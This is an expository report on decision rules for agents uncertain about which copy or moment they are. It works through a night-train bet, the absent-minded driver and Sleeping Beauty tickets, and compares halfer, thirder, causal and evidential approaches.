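# Ignoring which copy you are while learning about the world: a hybrid rule for decisions

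## Two kinds of information and the rule that treats them differently

The hybrid rule is a decision rule for agents that do not know which of several copies of themselves they are, or which of several moments in their lives they are in. An agent that follows it learns about the world in the usual way, by ruling out possibilities that conflict with its evidence. It then chooses one act for all the copies and moments that share its evidence, without ever betting on which one it is.

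The subject combines decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, with the theory of self-locating belief. Philosophers mostly discuss it through thought experiments about drugged sleepers and duplicated people. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives less exotic examples from computer science, such as a program that must forget private data after using them and a program that runs at many sites which cannot share what they know. The literature has no settled name for the rule. This report calls it "hybrid" because it updates on one kind of information and plans across the other.

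### The map and the marker

A passenger on a night train has taken a sleeping pill. She wakes at every stop, but the pill erases her memory of each waking, so every stop seems like the first. She hasn't seen the timetable, and initially gives probability 1/2 to the train not stopping, 1/4 to it stopping once and 1/4 to it stopping three times. Now she wakes and sees a dark platform.

How often the train stops is a world fact. It is true or false of a whole possible world, so the correct answer is the same for the passenger, the driver and a historian ten years later. But which stop the train is at now is self-locating information. The passenger could read the railway's complete log of the night and still not know which stop this is, because the log does not mark which entry is happening now.

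Philosophers represent world facts with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. An uncentered world is like a map, and a centered world is the same map with a "you are here" marker, which represents self-locating information. The night with three stops is one uncentered world, and it contains three centered worlds that fit what the passenger sees. An instance is one copy or moment of the agent at which the agent makes a choice. An information set is the set of all instances that have the same evidence and so cannot tell which one they are. The passenger's information set has four instances, one from the night with one stop and three from the night with three.

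### Updating and planning

Ordinary updating drops every world that conflicts with the evidence and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. Nobody wakes at a platform on the non-stop night, so updating drops that world. The other two worlds had probability 1/4 each and now have 1/2 each.

That calculation used only a world fact, that the train stopped at least once. The passenger also knows a first-person fact, "I am seeing a dark platform," which is true at some points of a world and false at others. Given a centered world, the probability of this observation is one or zero, because the marker is either on someone who sees the platform or on someone who doesn't. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) locates the dispute in how to get from these probabilities to the probability of the observation given the unmarked world.

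Thirding weights each world by the number of instances in it that have the present evidence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the same rule, stated for observers in general. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) instead weights each world by the fraction of observers or moments in a chosen reference class that have this evidence, so the weight depends on the class. If the class includes every moment of the passenger's night, her boarding and her arrival count too. If the class is minimal, it includes only the moments that have exactly her present evidence. The fraction is then one in every world where anybody has that evidence, so SSA only rules out the worlds where nobody does. Updating credences in worlds only in this way is called the Halfer Rule.

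| Rule | Weight of one-stop night | Weight of three-stop night | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding, SIA | 1 | 3 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| SSA, with boarding and arrival in the class | 1/3 | 3/5 | 5/14 and 9/14 |
| SSA with minimal class, Halfer Rule | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The words "thirder" and "halfer" come from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss. When the sleeper wakes, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3, and halfers keep it at 1/2.

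An agent can also choose a plan before it observes anything. Each plan assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and the agent uses its original probabilities to calculate the plan's expected value. The plan with the highest expected value is called the ex ante optimal policy. In everyday problems, following this plan leads to the same acts as updating on each observation and then choosing. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes a family of theories that choose the plan with the highest expected value and do not use observations to revise beliefs. It notes that the two procedures can lead to different acts in some problems where the payoff depends on how the agent would have acted after other observations.

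### Two ways to value an act

Suppose that at every stop another traveller offers the passenger a bet. This traveller drank the same draught and knows no more than she does. The passenger loses 5 if the train stops once tonight and wins 1 if it stops three times.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it brings about. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* sums it up as doing your best to improve the world you find yourself in. Accepting the bet at this platform has no effect at the other platforms. A passenger who reasons causally therefore treats her behaviour there as fixed and counts a win on the three-stop night as worth 1.

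Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by what one should expect on learning that one takes it. Gallow summarizes this as the advice to give yourself good news. Since every waking is alike for the passenger, her accepting now is excellent evidence that she accepts at every stop, so under EDT a win on the three-stop night is worth 3. Newcomb's problem is the standard case that separates EDT from CDT. An agent can take an opaque box alone or also take a smaller sure sum beside it, and a predictor has put a million dollars in the box if it foresaw that the agent would take only the box. CDT recommends taking both, while EDT recommends taking only the box. The best advance plan is also to take only the box, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

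### The rule and its rivals

An agent follows the hybrid rule in two steps. It drops the worlds in which no instance has its present evidence and rescales the others. Then it chooses the act that is best if every instance with that evidence takes it. With *O* for the observation, *w* for a world and *U* for value, it chooses the act *a* that maximises

Σ*w* P(*w* | some instance in *w* observes *O*) × U(*w* if every instance observing *O* does *a*)

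The sum runs over all worlds and has no term for the chance of being a particular instance. *U* is the value of the world as a whole, so the formula suits an agent that cares equally about what all its instances receive. For the passenger, accepting the bet gives 1/2 × (−5) + 1/2 × 3 = −1 and refusing gives 0, so she refuses.

A passenger who updates on everything, including self-locating information, begins with thirding. If she also values acts evidentially, accepting comes to 1/4 × (−5) + 3/4 × 3 = +1, so she takes the bet. That is a poor policy when evaluated the evening before, since it comes to 1/4 × (−5) + 1/4 × 3 = −1/2. Her mistake, if it is one, is counting the three wakings twice, in the probabilities and again in the payoff. If she combines thirding with CDT instead, she counts them only in the probabilities, gets 1/4 × (−5) + 3/4 × 1 = −1/2, and refuses. This agrees with the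 hybrid rule because both tests for accepting a bet can be written as the same sum, as Conitzer (2015) does in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Each world contributes its probability, times the number of instances there with the present evidence, times the stake per instance.

The opposite extreme is full updatelessness, which means following the best advance plan and never dropping a world because of what one has observed. This makes no difference to the bet as described, since nothing happens on the non-stop night whatever the passenger's policy is. It matters when the payoff in a dropped world depends on her policy. Suppose the railway pays her 8 after a non-stop night if it correctly predicts that she would have accepted the bet on waking. Accepting is now worth 1/2 × 8 − 1/2 = 3.5 in advance, so a fully updateless passenger accepts. A passenger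 who follows the hybrid rule wakes at the platform, infers that the non-stop night did not happen, values the bet at −1 as before, and refuses.

The formula leaves open what the agent does after observations other than *O*, although those acts may affect the payoff too. Tewolde and colleagues close the gap by holding them fixed. They call a strategy an equilibrium if, at each information set it reaches, no change at that set alone would improve matters. This makes the test local, and an agent can pass it and still be badly placed. Their running example has two information sets, with acts L, C and R at one and X and Y at the other, and an expected payoff of

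5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y)

Playing R and Y yields 1. Given R, switching to X would bring nothing, and given Y, no choice is better than R. Yet an even mixture of L and R, followed by X, yields 5/4. In games like this, where an act matters only in the courses of events in which the agent takes it, the best advance plan also always passes the test. The railway case is not such a game, because the railway pays for a bet that nobody made.

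### One rule under several names

The literature describes the rule as EDT combined with the Halfer Rule, with "generalized double halving", or with SSA using a minimal reference class. These descriptions come from different traditions, so it is worth checking that they give the same probabilities.

The Halfer Rule, as Conitzer (2015) states it in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, sets the probabilities of uncentered worlds that the centered evidence rules out to zero and rescales the rest, keeping their ratios. He takes the name from the philosopher Rachael Briggs and finds the same rule in work by Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham, though he thinks it is fatally flawed as an account of belief. DiGiovanni uses almost the same words to define minimal-class SSA, which updates only by ruling out worlds in which nobody has the given evidence. Generalized double halving, as Tewolde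 and colleagues present it, is a formula for games. It takes each complete course of play, from the opening move to the payoff, that passes through the present information set at least once, and divides its old probability by the total probability of reaching that set. All other courses of play get probability zero, and passing through the set more than once adds no weight. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proposed the same formula in 1997 as "z-consistency".

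All three give a world a factor of one if it contains the evidence anywhere and zero otherwise. They differ only in what they count as a world. A course of play includes the agent's own moves. This matters when an earlier choice decides whether a later instance exists, as it does for the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell whether he has already passed a junction.

"Halfer" alone is a less reliable label, because David Lewis, who defended the answer 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty, held that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. If the passenger reasoned as Lewis did, she would first divide the three-stop night's 1/2 equally among its three stops, giving each 1/6. On learning that this is the first stop, she would raise her credence in the one-stop night to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence stays at 1/2 because the news excludes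 no world. Double halving is called "double" because the credence is 1/2 both before and after such news.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes a theory similar to the hybrid rule. It replaces probabilities of being one instance or another with beliefs about how the decisions of similar agents are linked. Armstrong places it closer to EDT than to CDT. But he also calls it the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, which makes it closer to the policy of never dropping a world than to the hybrid rule.

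### Strict and wide versions

A difference remains in choosing how to act. Suppose some stations have green lamps and others red, and the colour is unrelated to the timetable. The passenger wakes under a green lamp. In which other wakings should she assume that the same choice is made as the one she makes now?

Under the strict version of the hybrid rule, she counts only instances with exactly the same evidence as hers, which are those under green lamps. The formula above uses this version, and Tewolde and colleagues build it into their definition of EDT. Under the wide version, she counts every instance whose act is correlated with her own, including those under red lamps, because someone who accepts a bet under a green lamp will very probably accept it under a red one. In Conitzer's algebra, the two versions differ in one term, the amount she expects from bets made with other evidence.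 This amount depends on her current choice under the wide version, but under the strict version it is the same whether she accepts or refuses, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Conitzer thinks an evidential decision theorist cannot justify the strict version. If we see Kim treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well, and it would be absurd to expect kindness only towards people on her left. He allows that the restriction would be reasonable if a neurological examination showed that separate parts of the agent's brain handle decisions in rooms of different colours. But an examination might instead show that colour plays no part in her decisions, and a theory of rational choice has to handle that case too.

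This is convincing as an argument about evidence, but it does not refute someone who adopts the strict version as a planning rule in its own right, on the ground that an information set is the smallest unit to which a plan can assign an act. The wide version can also lead to a sure loss, as Conitzer shows, because an agent that uses it drops worlds according to its exact evidence but counts effects of its act that extend beyond that evidence.

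### What counts as failure

Most authors say a rule fails when following it gives an agent a lower expected payoff, calculated before any observation, than the best plan made in advance. The passenger who updates on everything and takes the original bet has an expected payoff 1/2 lower than that plan's.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Accepting them all is a more serious failure than falling short of the best advance plan. An agent who does so has also fallen short of that plan, since she could have planned to refuse every bet and lost nothing. But an agent can fall short of the plan without guaranteeing herself a loss, as the passenger does with her bad bet, which still wins her 3 if the train stops three times. Conitzer counts a Dutch book against an agent only if the procedure for offering the bets uses no information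 that the agent lacks. A bookmaker who approached the passenger only at first stops would break this condition, and an alert passenger would learn from the offer which stop she was at. When the condition holds, she can know the bookmaker's entire strategy in advance and still accept the losing bets, so Conitzer takes such a loss to indicate some degree of irrationality.

Some authors reject the standard. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) argues against drawing conclusions about rational belief and preference from the way an agent's choices add up over time. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* holds that Beauty's exposure to Dutch books does not show she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. DiGiovanni objects that a person who has already woken no longer occupies the earlier standpoint from which the loss looked certain. He thinks she should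 consider the acts open to her now, in light of what she now believes. He grants that she would have bound herself beforehand to refuse the losing combination if she had been able to, but he denies that this plan has any authority over someone who never had the chance to adopt it.

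## The absent-minded driver

Unlike the train passenger, who can rule out the non-stop night when she wakes, the absent-minded driver learns nothing about the world, yet his best plan seems to change once he starts to carry it out. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes him in a bar, planning his trip home. He lives off the second exit of a highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and has to sleep at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other, so he will not be able to tell which it is.

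The two exits therefore belong to one information set, and the driver may go through it twice on a single trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call this feature absentmindedness. It does not require a bad memory, since a driver might picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to infer that he is at the seventeenth. The driver could also stand for an organisation that sends one instruction to several agents who act at different times, an interpretation Piccione and Rubinstein take from a 1957 paper by Isbell.

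### The plan made in the bar

Any plan must give the same instruction for both exits. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, and neither gets the driver home. He can do better if he carries a biased coin and tosses it afresh at each exit. Let *p* be the probability that the coin tells him to continue. He ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − *p*, at home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and at the motel with probability *p*². The advance value of the plan is

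V(*p*) = 0 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this function is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. So the best advance plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, and its value is 4/3. Deciding by a fair coin would give 5/4.

Agents rarely gain by randomising. Isbell proved, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove again, that an agent without absentmindedness always has an unrandomised plan at least as good as any randomised one. The driver gains because he needs to do different things at two places he cannot tell apart, and tossing a coin makes that possible.

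### Second thoughts at the exit

The problem is easiest to see when the driver has no coin. He plans to continue, since 1 is better than 0. When he reaches an exit, he gives each exit probability 1/2, because under his plan he will pass both. Leaving now has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel, so he wants to leave. But if he is someone who leaves, he cannot have passed the first exit, so he must be at it now and ought to continue. He keeps changing his mind, although his preferences are the same as before and he was always certain that he would reach an exit.

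The coin does not remove the conflict. Let α be the driver's credence that he is at the first exit. If he is there, using *p* for the rest of the trip is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second exit, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. The value of using *p* from now on is therefore

α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*)

For a fixed α of at least 3/7, this is highest at *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α). It equals the planned 2/3 only if α = 1, that is, if the driver is certain he hasn't passed an exit yet. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable. Under the plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so it seems natural to divide his credence between them in the ratio 1 to 2/3, which gives α = 3/5. He then prefers *p* = 1/3, which he values at 9/5, to the planned 2/3, which he values at 8/5.

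Continuing with probability 1/3 isn't a resting place either. A driver who planned to do that would rarely reach the second exit, so his credence in being at the first would be 3/4, and he would want to revise the plan again. For credence and plan to agree, α must equal 1/(1 + *p*). Putting this into the formula for the best *p* gives

*p* = 7/6 − (1 + *p*)/2, so *p* = 4/9

Leaving with probability 5/9 is therefore the only plan the driver would not want to revise on the road. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, which is 4/27 less than that of the best plan.

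### Counting the second exit twice

The sum that the driver uses on the road counts the second exit twice. The first term, 4*p* − 3*p*², is the value of the whole trip from the first exit onwards, so it already includes what he gets if he reaches the second. The other term adds the second exit again, as a place where he might be now. Leaving is the right choice there, so the extra weight pushes him towards leaving. The passenger who updated on everything made the same mistake with her bet.

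An evidential decision theorist would do the calculation slightly differently. Choosing *p* now is evidence that the driver also used *p* at any earlier exit, so α should change with the choice and should not stay fixed while he compares options. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, puts α = 1/(1 + *p*) into the sum from the start. The result can be written as

2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*)

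This is the advance value multiplied by 2/(1 + *p*). The multiplier falls from 2 to 1 as *p* rises from 0 to 1, so it favours leaving, and the best *p* is about 0.53. The multiplier appears because thirding gives double weight in the probabilities to home and the motel, which both lie beyond the first exit, while the payoffs already assume that he follows the same policy at both exits.

### Controlling only the present act

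Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but deny any paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), responding at the end of the same journal symposium in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote the paper's two main premises. The first is that the driver at an intersection can determine his action only there, and not at the other intersection. The second is that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other", and that the driver knows this.

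These premises lead to a two-part test. The driver takes as given some probability *q* of continuing at the other exit and works out the best thing to do at this one. A plan passes if the best present act can be the same as the behaviour he took as given. His credence in being at the first exit is 1/(1 + *q*), and his credence in being at the second is *q*/(1 + *q*). If he leaves now, he gets 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first:

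leaving = 4*q*/(1 + *q*)

If he continues at the first exit, he arrives at the second and can expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. If he continues at the second exit, he gets 1. Together:

continuing = (4 − 3*q* + *q*)/(1 + *q*) = (4 − 2*q*)/(1 + *q*)

Leaving and continuing are equally good when 4*q* = 4 − 2*q*, so *q* = 2/3, and each is then worth 8/5. With a lower *q* he would rather continue for certain, and with a higher *q* he would rather leave for certain. In both cases his present act differs from the behaviour he assumed, so the best advance plan, *q* = 2/3, is the only one that passes.

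This agreement arises because continuing is better than leaving by (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*), and the numerator is the slope of the advance value at *q*. A driver therefore expects to gain by changing only his present act exactly when a slight change to the whole plan would have raised its advance value. Tewolde and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, a player following the best advance plan expects no gain from changing only his present act.

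Schwarz objects that the test identifies one acceptable plan but does not rank the others, so the driver can't use it to work out how much to pay for a fair coin if no better one is for sale. Schwarz also finds the driver's certainty about *q* hard to explain. If the driver knows that *q* = 2/3, he is indifferent between all his options and knows that he would be just as indifferent at the other exit, so it is unclear why he should expect to continue there with probability 2/3 and not some other. Schwarz also claims that no plan passes if the first exit leads to another motel worth 1, but this seems to be a slip. The advantage of continuing is then (3 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*), which is zero at *q* = 1/2, so that plan passes, and it is also the best advance plan.

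A driver without a coin is in a worse position, because neither plan available to him passes the test. At each exit, he should do the opposite of what he expects to do at the other. Aumann and his co-authors did not think this version particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that rationality is always relative to a given set of alternatives, and that it isn't obvious the set must include a random device.

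Piccione and Rubinstein also challenge the premise about control. The symposium's critics had described the idea of changing one's behaviour at both exits as a "mysterious psychic process". In response, they ask what equally mysterious process convinces a driver that changing his present act has no bearing on what he will do when identical circumstances recur. This is in effect the evidential decision theorist's objection to CDT.

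### Other replies in the symposium

Most of the other contributors also defended 2/3, but changed different parts of the story to reach it. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that a properly formulated problem never puts two decision points from the same path into one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would think about the drive this way. They also note a second equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. This gets the pair home half the time, for an expected payoff of 2, which is more than any plan can achieve for the original driver.

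Battigalli (1997) lets a driver who reconsiders change his present act and his acts at any information sets that his original plan would never have reached. He argues that nobody can pass on new orders to an agent who is already acting under the old ones. The highway has no unreached information sets, so the driver controls only his present act and 2/3 is again stable. Piccione and Rubinstein think the idea suits a team with poor communication, but they point out that an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position may still be able to send an order to fire.

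Halpern assumes that the driver reviews his plan only the first time he reaches an exit, so α equals 1 and the value on the road equals the value in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to make sense of. A driver who wants to change his plan might reason that he must be at the first exit, because he would have changed it at the first opportunity. But if he wants to keep the plan, he could be at either exit.

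Lipman sets out the assumption behind 4/9, that the driver will follow whatever strategy he picks now both here and at any later exit. Lipman objects to the view that there is one true way to model an agent with imperfect recall, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree with him. They say they are still confused about how to resolve the paradox, though in their original paper they called commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

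Grove and Halpern raise a separate problem, which remains even if the driver keeps to his plan. In the bar he values the plan at 4/3. At an exit, with credence 3/5 in being at the first, he values the same plan at 8/5, so he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to end the trip, though he would have thought it fair an hour earlier. They show that the discrepancy disappears if he uses halfer credences, which divide the old probability of each complete course of events among the exits on that course.

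Aumann, Hart and Perry defend the change in value in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*. At each intersection a passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits, and at each the car continues with probability 1/2. One ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average, because it wins with probability 1/4. But a passenger who buys at every intersection gains $5 on average:

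1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × (200 − 60) = 5

The ticket is a bad buy at the first intersection but a good one at the second, and the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. The hybrid rule also recommends buying. It keeps the probability of passing both exits at 1/4 and accounts for the second ticket in the payoffs.

### The hybrid rule on the highway

Every possible trip includes the first exit, so seeing an exit rules out no world and the first step of the hybrid rule changes nothing. In the second step, the driver looks for the *p* that is best if he uses it at every exit he reaches. He maximises 4*p* − 3*p*², which gives *p* = 2/3 and a value of 4/3. He does not need the credence α for this. If he has no coin, he compares 1 for always continuing with 0 for always leaving, and continues.

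The hybrid rule applies Aumann, Hart and Perry's second premise earlier than they do. They evaluate the driver's act at the present exit while holding his act at the other exit fixed, and use the similarity of the two exits only to check the result. Under the hybrid rule, the driver assumes from the start that he makes the same choice at both exits.

The hybrid rule leaves out α even though the driver does not know where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein give a reason why "I am at the second exit" may not belong in an expected-utility calculation. In Leonard Savage's theory, the standard foundation for such calculations, a state of the world has to be independent of the agent's act. But whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first, and so on the policy he is now choosing. They suggest that one way out is to stop maximising expected utility over beliefs of this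 kind, as the hybrid rule does.

A driver who assigns credences to his location can still reach *p* = 2/3 if he combines halfer credences with EDT. Schwarz shows that the location terms then cancel, leaving 4*p* − 3*p*². But with *p* = 2/3, his version gives the driver credence 1/3 in each of three possibilities: he is at the first exit and about to leave, at the first exit and about to continue, or at the second exit. If he supposes that he is at the first exit, he must therefore expect the coin to send him on with probability 1/2, which is odd because he knows that its bias is 2/3. The hybrid rule avoids this because it assigns probabilities only to complete courses of events. Schwarz later argued in *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015) that the analysis depends both on the choice between halfing and thirding and on the choice between evidential and causal decision theory.

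The table compares the main approaches and gives each plan's value as calculated in the bar. The row for halfer credences with control over only the present exit comes from repeating the indifference calculation with credence 1 − *q*/2 in being at the first exit.

| Credence about location | Exits at which the choice applies | Probability of continuing | Advance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding, held fixed while choosing | This one and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
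| Thirding, changing with the choice | Both | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Thirding | This one only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Halfer | This one only | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Halfer, or none (hybrid rule) | Both | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Thirding reaches the best plan when the driver controls one exit, and halfing reaches it when his choice applies to both. The other combinations do worse, though a halfer who controls one exit loses less than 0.02.

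Piccione and Rubinstein propose a further test. At each exit, a driver runs a program that computes the rational strategy. Before carrying it out, the program lets him type Y to go ahead or N to switch to a program that continues with some other probability *p*\* from then on. A rational driver should presumably always type Y. But if the program computes a 2/3 probability of continuing and the driver has credence 3/5 in being at the first exit, typing N looks better to him when *p*\* = 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein note that, if he evaluates offers this way, only the plan of leaving with probability 5/9 never gives him a reason to type N. Under the hybrid rule, the driver considers what happens if he types N whenever he gets the chance. He then does so at the first exit, and the new program controls the entire trip. That is worth 4*p*\* − 3*p*\*², which is never more than the 4/3 he expects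 from the original program, so he types Y.

### A coin and two signs

The driver learns nothing about the world from seeing an exit, so the original case tests only the planning half of the rule. Suppose that the power company tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cut the electricity in his street tonight. If the coin lands heads, the payoffs stay at 0, 4 and 1. If it lands tails, he would come home to a dark house, and the payoffs are 0, 2 and 1. The driver doesn't know the result when he leaves the bar, but identical signs at the two exits show it. He learns a world fact from the sign he sees, but because the signs are identical, it doesn't help him answer the self-locating question of which exit he is at.

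A driver who follows the hybrid rule reads the sign and drops the worlds in which the coin landed the other way. After heads he faces the original problem, so he continues with probability 2/3 and expects 4/3. After tails the value of continuing with probability *p* is

2*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 2*p* − *p*²

This is highest at *p* = 1, so he drives on to the motel and gets 1. Averaged over the two coin outcomes, his policy yields 1/2 × 4/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 7/6.

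If he ignored the sign, he would have to use the same probability in both cases. His expected payoff would be the average of the two functions, 3*p* − 2*p*², which has a maximum of 9/8 at *p* = 3/4. Ignoring the sign therefore lowers his expected payoff by 1/24. Full updatelessness does not require him to ignore the sign, because the best advance plan is the one the hybrid rule recommends, which is to continue with probability 2/3 after heads and with certainty after tails.

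Updating on everything is worse than not reading the sign at all. A driver who updates on everything reads the sign, then re-optimises using a credence about which exit he is at, as in the argument for 4/9. After heads he continues with probability 4/9, for an expected payoff of 32/27. After tails he continues with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 8/9. He averages 28/27, or about 1.04, against 1.125 for the driver who never looks at the sign, because he loses more by double counting the second exit than he gains by learning how the coin landed.

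The signs don't have to be reliable. Suppose that the two always agree with each other but are both wrong with probability 1/4. After a sign that reads "heads", the driver gives heads a probability of 3/4, and the value of *p* becomes

3/4 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 1/4 × (2*p* − *p*²) = 3.5*p* − 2.5*p*²

He continues with probability 7/10. After a sign that reads "tails", he continues with probability 5/6. The policy is worth 17/15 (about 1.13), between the 9/8 he would get with no sign and the 7/6 he would get with a perfect one.

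The hybrid rule matches the best advance plan here because the problem splits into two independent parts. With perfect signs, the advance value of continuing with probability *p*₁ after heads and *p*₂ after tails is

1/2 × (4*p*₁ − 3*p*₁²) + 1/2 × (2*p*₂ − *p*₂²)

No term in the sum contains both probabilities, so the driver can choose *p*₁ without considering what he would have done after tails. Dropping the tails world removes only a part of the sum that his choice could not affect. This condition fails in the example of the railway that paid the passenger for a bet she would have accepted.

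## Sleeping Beauty's bets

Sleeping Beauty's bets are simpler than the absent-minded driver's choices, which interact because what he would do at the second exit matters only if he passes the first. She can bet each time she wakes and her winnings add up, so it is easier to separate the effect of her beliefs on a decision from the effect of her decision theory.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed Heads?

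### One half or one third

Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow Heads.

The philosopher Adam Elga gave another argument for 1/3 in 2000. After Tails, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should think them equally likely. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night instead of Sunday without changing when they wake her. If they did, and told her on Monday what day it was, she should give Heads a credence of 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. So Monday with Heads is as likely as Monday with Tails. All three possible wakings are therefore equally likely, and only one of them happens if the coin lands Heads.

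Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 against both arguments. If a game pays 1 on Heads and 2 on Tails, a third of the long-run winnings come from Heads, but the probability of Heads is still 1/2. Zhang thinks that counting wakings gives a share of this kind, not a probability. Against Elga, Zhang argues that moving the toss to Monday night gives Beauty extra information. When she learns that it is Monday, she also learns that the coin is still untossed, which isn't true in the original story. If the toss stays on Sunday, Zhang gives Monday with Heads a probability of 1/2 and Monday with Tails 1/4. Learning that it is Monday then raises the probability of Heads to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3.

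The comparison with the game shows there is more than one way to count, but it doesn't show that counting wakings is wrong. The reply to Elga is weaker because it assumes that Monday with Heads has a probability of 1/2, which is the number in dispute. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) also reports general agreement that the timing of the toss makes no difference.

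Zhang defends David Lewis's version of halfing. Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book against it. On Sunday, Beauty pays 1/2 for a ticket that pays 1 on Tails. On Monday, the bookmaker tells her what day it is, and she pays 2/3 for a ticket that pays 1 on Heads. She has spent 7/6 and exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 1/6 either way. EDT doesn't help her, because once she knows the day, there is no other waking at which she faces the same choice. But as Conitzer notes, the Dutch book doesn't work against double halfers, whose credence in Heads stays at 1/2 when they learn it is Monday.

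Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against Lewis's version by supposing that Beauty dreams. While she is dreaming, her credence in Heads is 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she learns that today is a day on which they wake her, and updating on this lowers her credence in Heads below 1/2. Ackermans argues that Lewisian halfers already accept every principle the argument uses. The argument doesn't work against the Halfer Rule, because the researchers wake her on at least one day whether the coin landed Heads or Tails, so what she learns rules out neither outcome.

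### Four buyers of one ticket

Combining the two credences with the two decision theories gives four agents: a causal halfer, a causal thirder, an evidential halfer and an evidential thirder. The evidential halfer follows the hybrid rule if she uses the Halfer Rule and not Lewis's version.

At every waking, a bookmaker offers Beauty a ticket that costs *c* and pays 1 if the coin landed Heads. She can buy one ticket after Heads, gaining 1 − *c*, and two after Tails, losing *c* on each. As with the train passenger's bet, a causal decision theorist considers only the ticket she is being offered, while an evidential decision theorist counts both tickets after Tails, for a total loss of 2*c*.

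The highest acceptable price is the *c* at which the value of buying is zero. The table's last column gives this price for a version in which the researchers wake her 100 times after Tails.

| Agent | Value of buying | Highest price | With 100 wakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 1/2 × (1 − *c*) − 1/2 × *c* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Causal thirder | 1/3 × (1 − *c*) − 2/3 × *c* | 1/3 | 1/101 |
| Evidential halfer (hybrid rule) | 1/2 × (1 − *c*) − 1/2 × 2*c* | 1/3 | 1/101 |
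| Evidential thirder | 1/3 × (1 − *c*) − 2/3 × 2*c* | 1/5 | 1/10,001 |

On Sunday, a plan to buy at every waking has an expected value of 1/2 × (1 − *c*) − 1/2 × 2*c*. The evidential halfer uses the same sum when she wakes, so her limit of 1/3 is also the limit under the best advance plan. The causal thirder has the same limit, just as she agreed with the hybrid rule about the passenger's bet.

The causal halfer doesn't count the extra waking, so she will pay 0.4 for a ticket, although a policy of buying at that price loses 0.1 on average. The evidential thirder counts the extra waking twice, so she refuses to pay 0.25, although a policy of buying at that price would gain her 0.125 on average.

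The evidential halfer thinks Heads is as likely as Tails, but she won't pay more than 1/3 for a ticket on Heads because she will pay for it twice if the coin landed Tails. A shopper would be just as cautious about a raffle ticket if the shop charged her card twice whenever the ticket lost. *When betting odds and credences come apart*, a 2011 paper in *Analysis*, argues on similar lines that Beauty's credences need not match her fair betting odds.

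### Two sure losses

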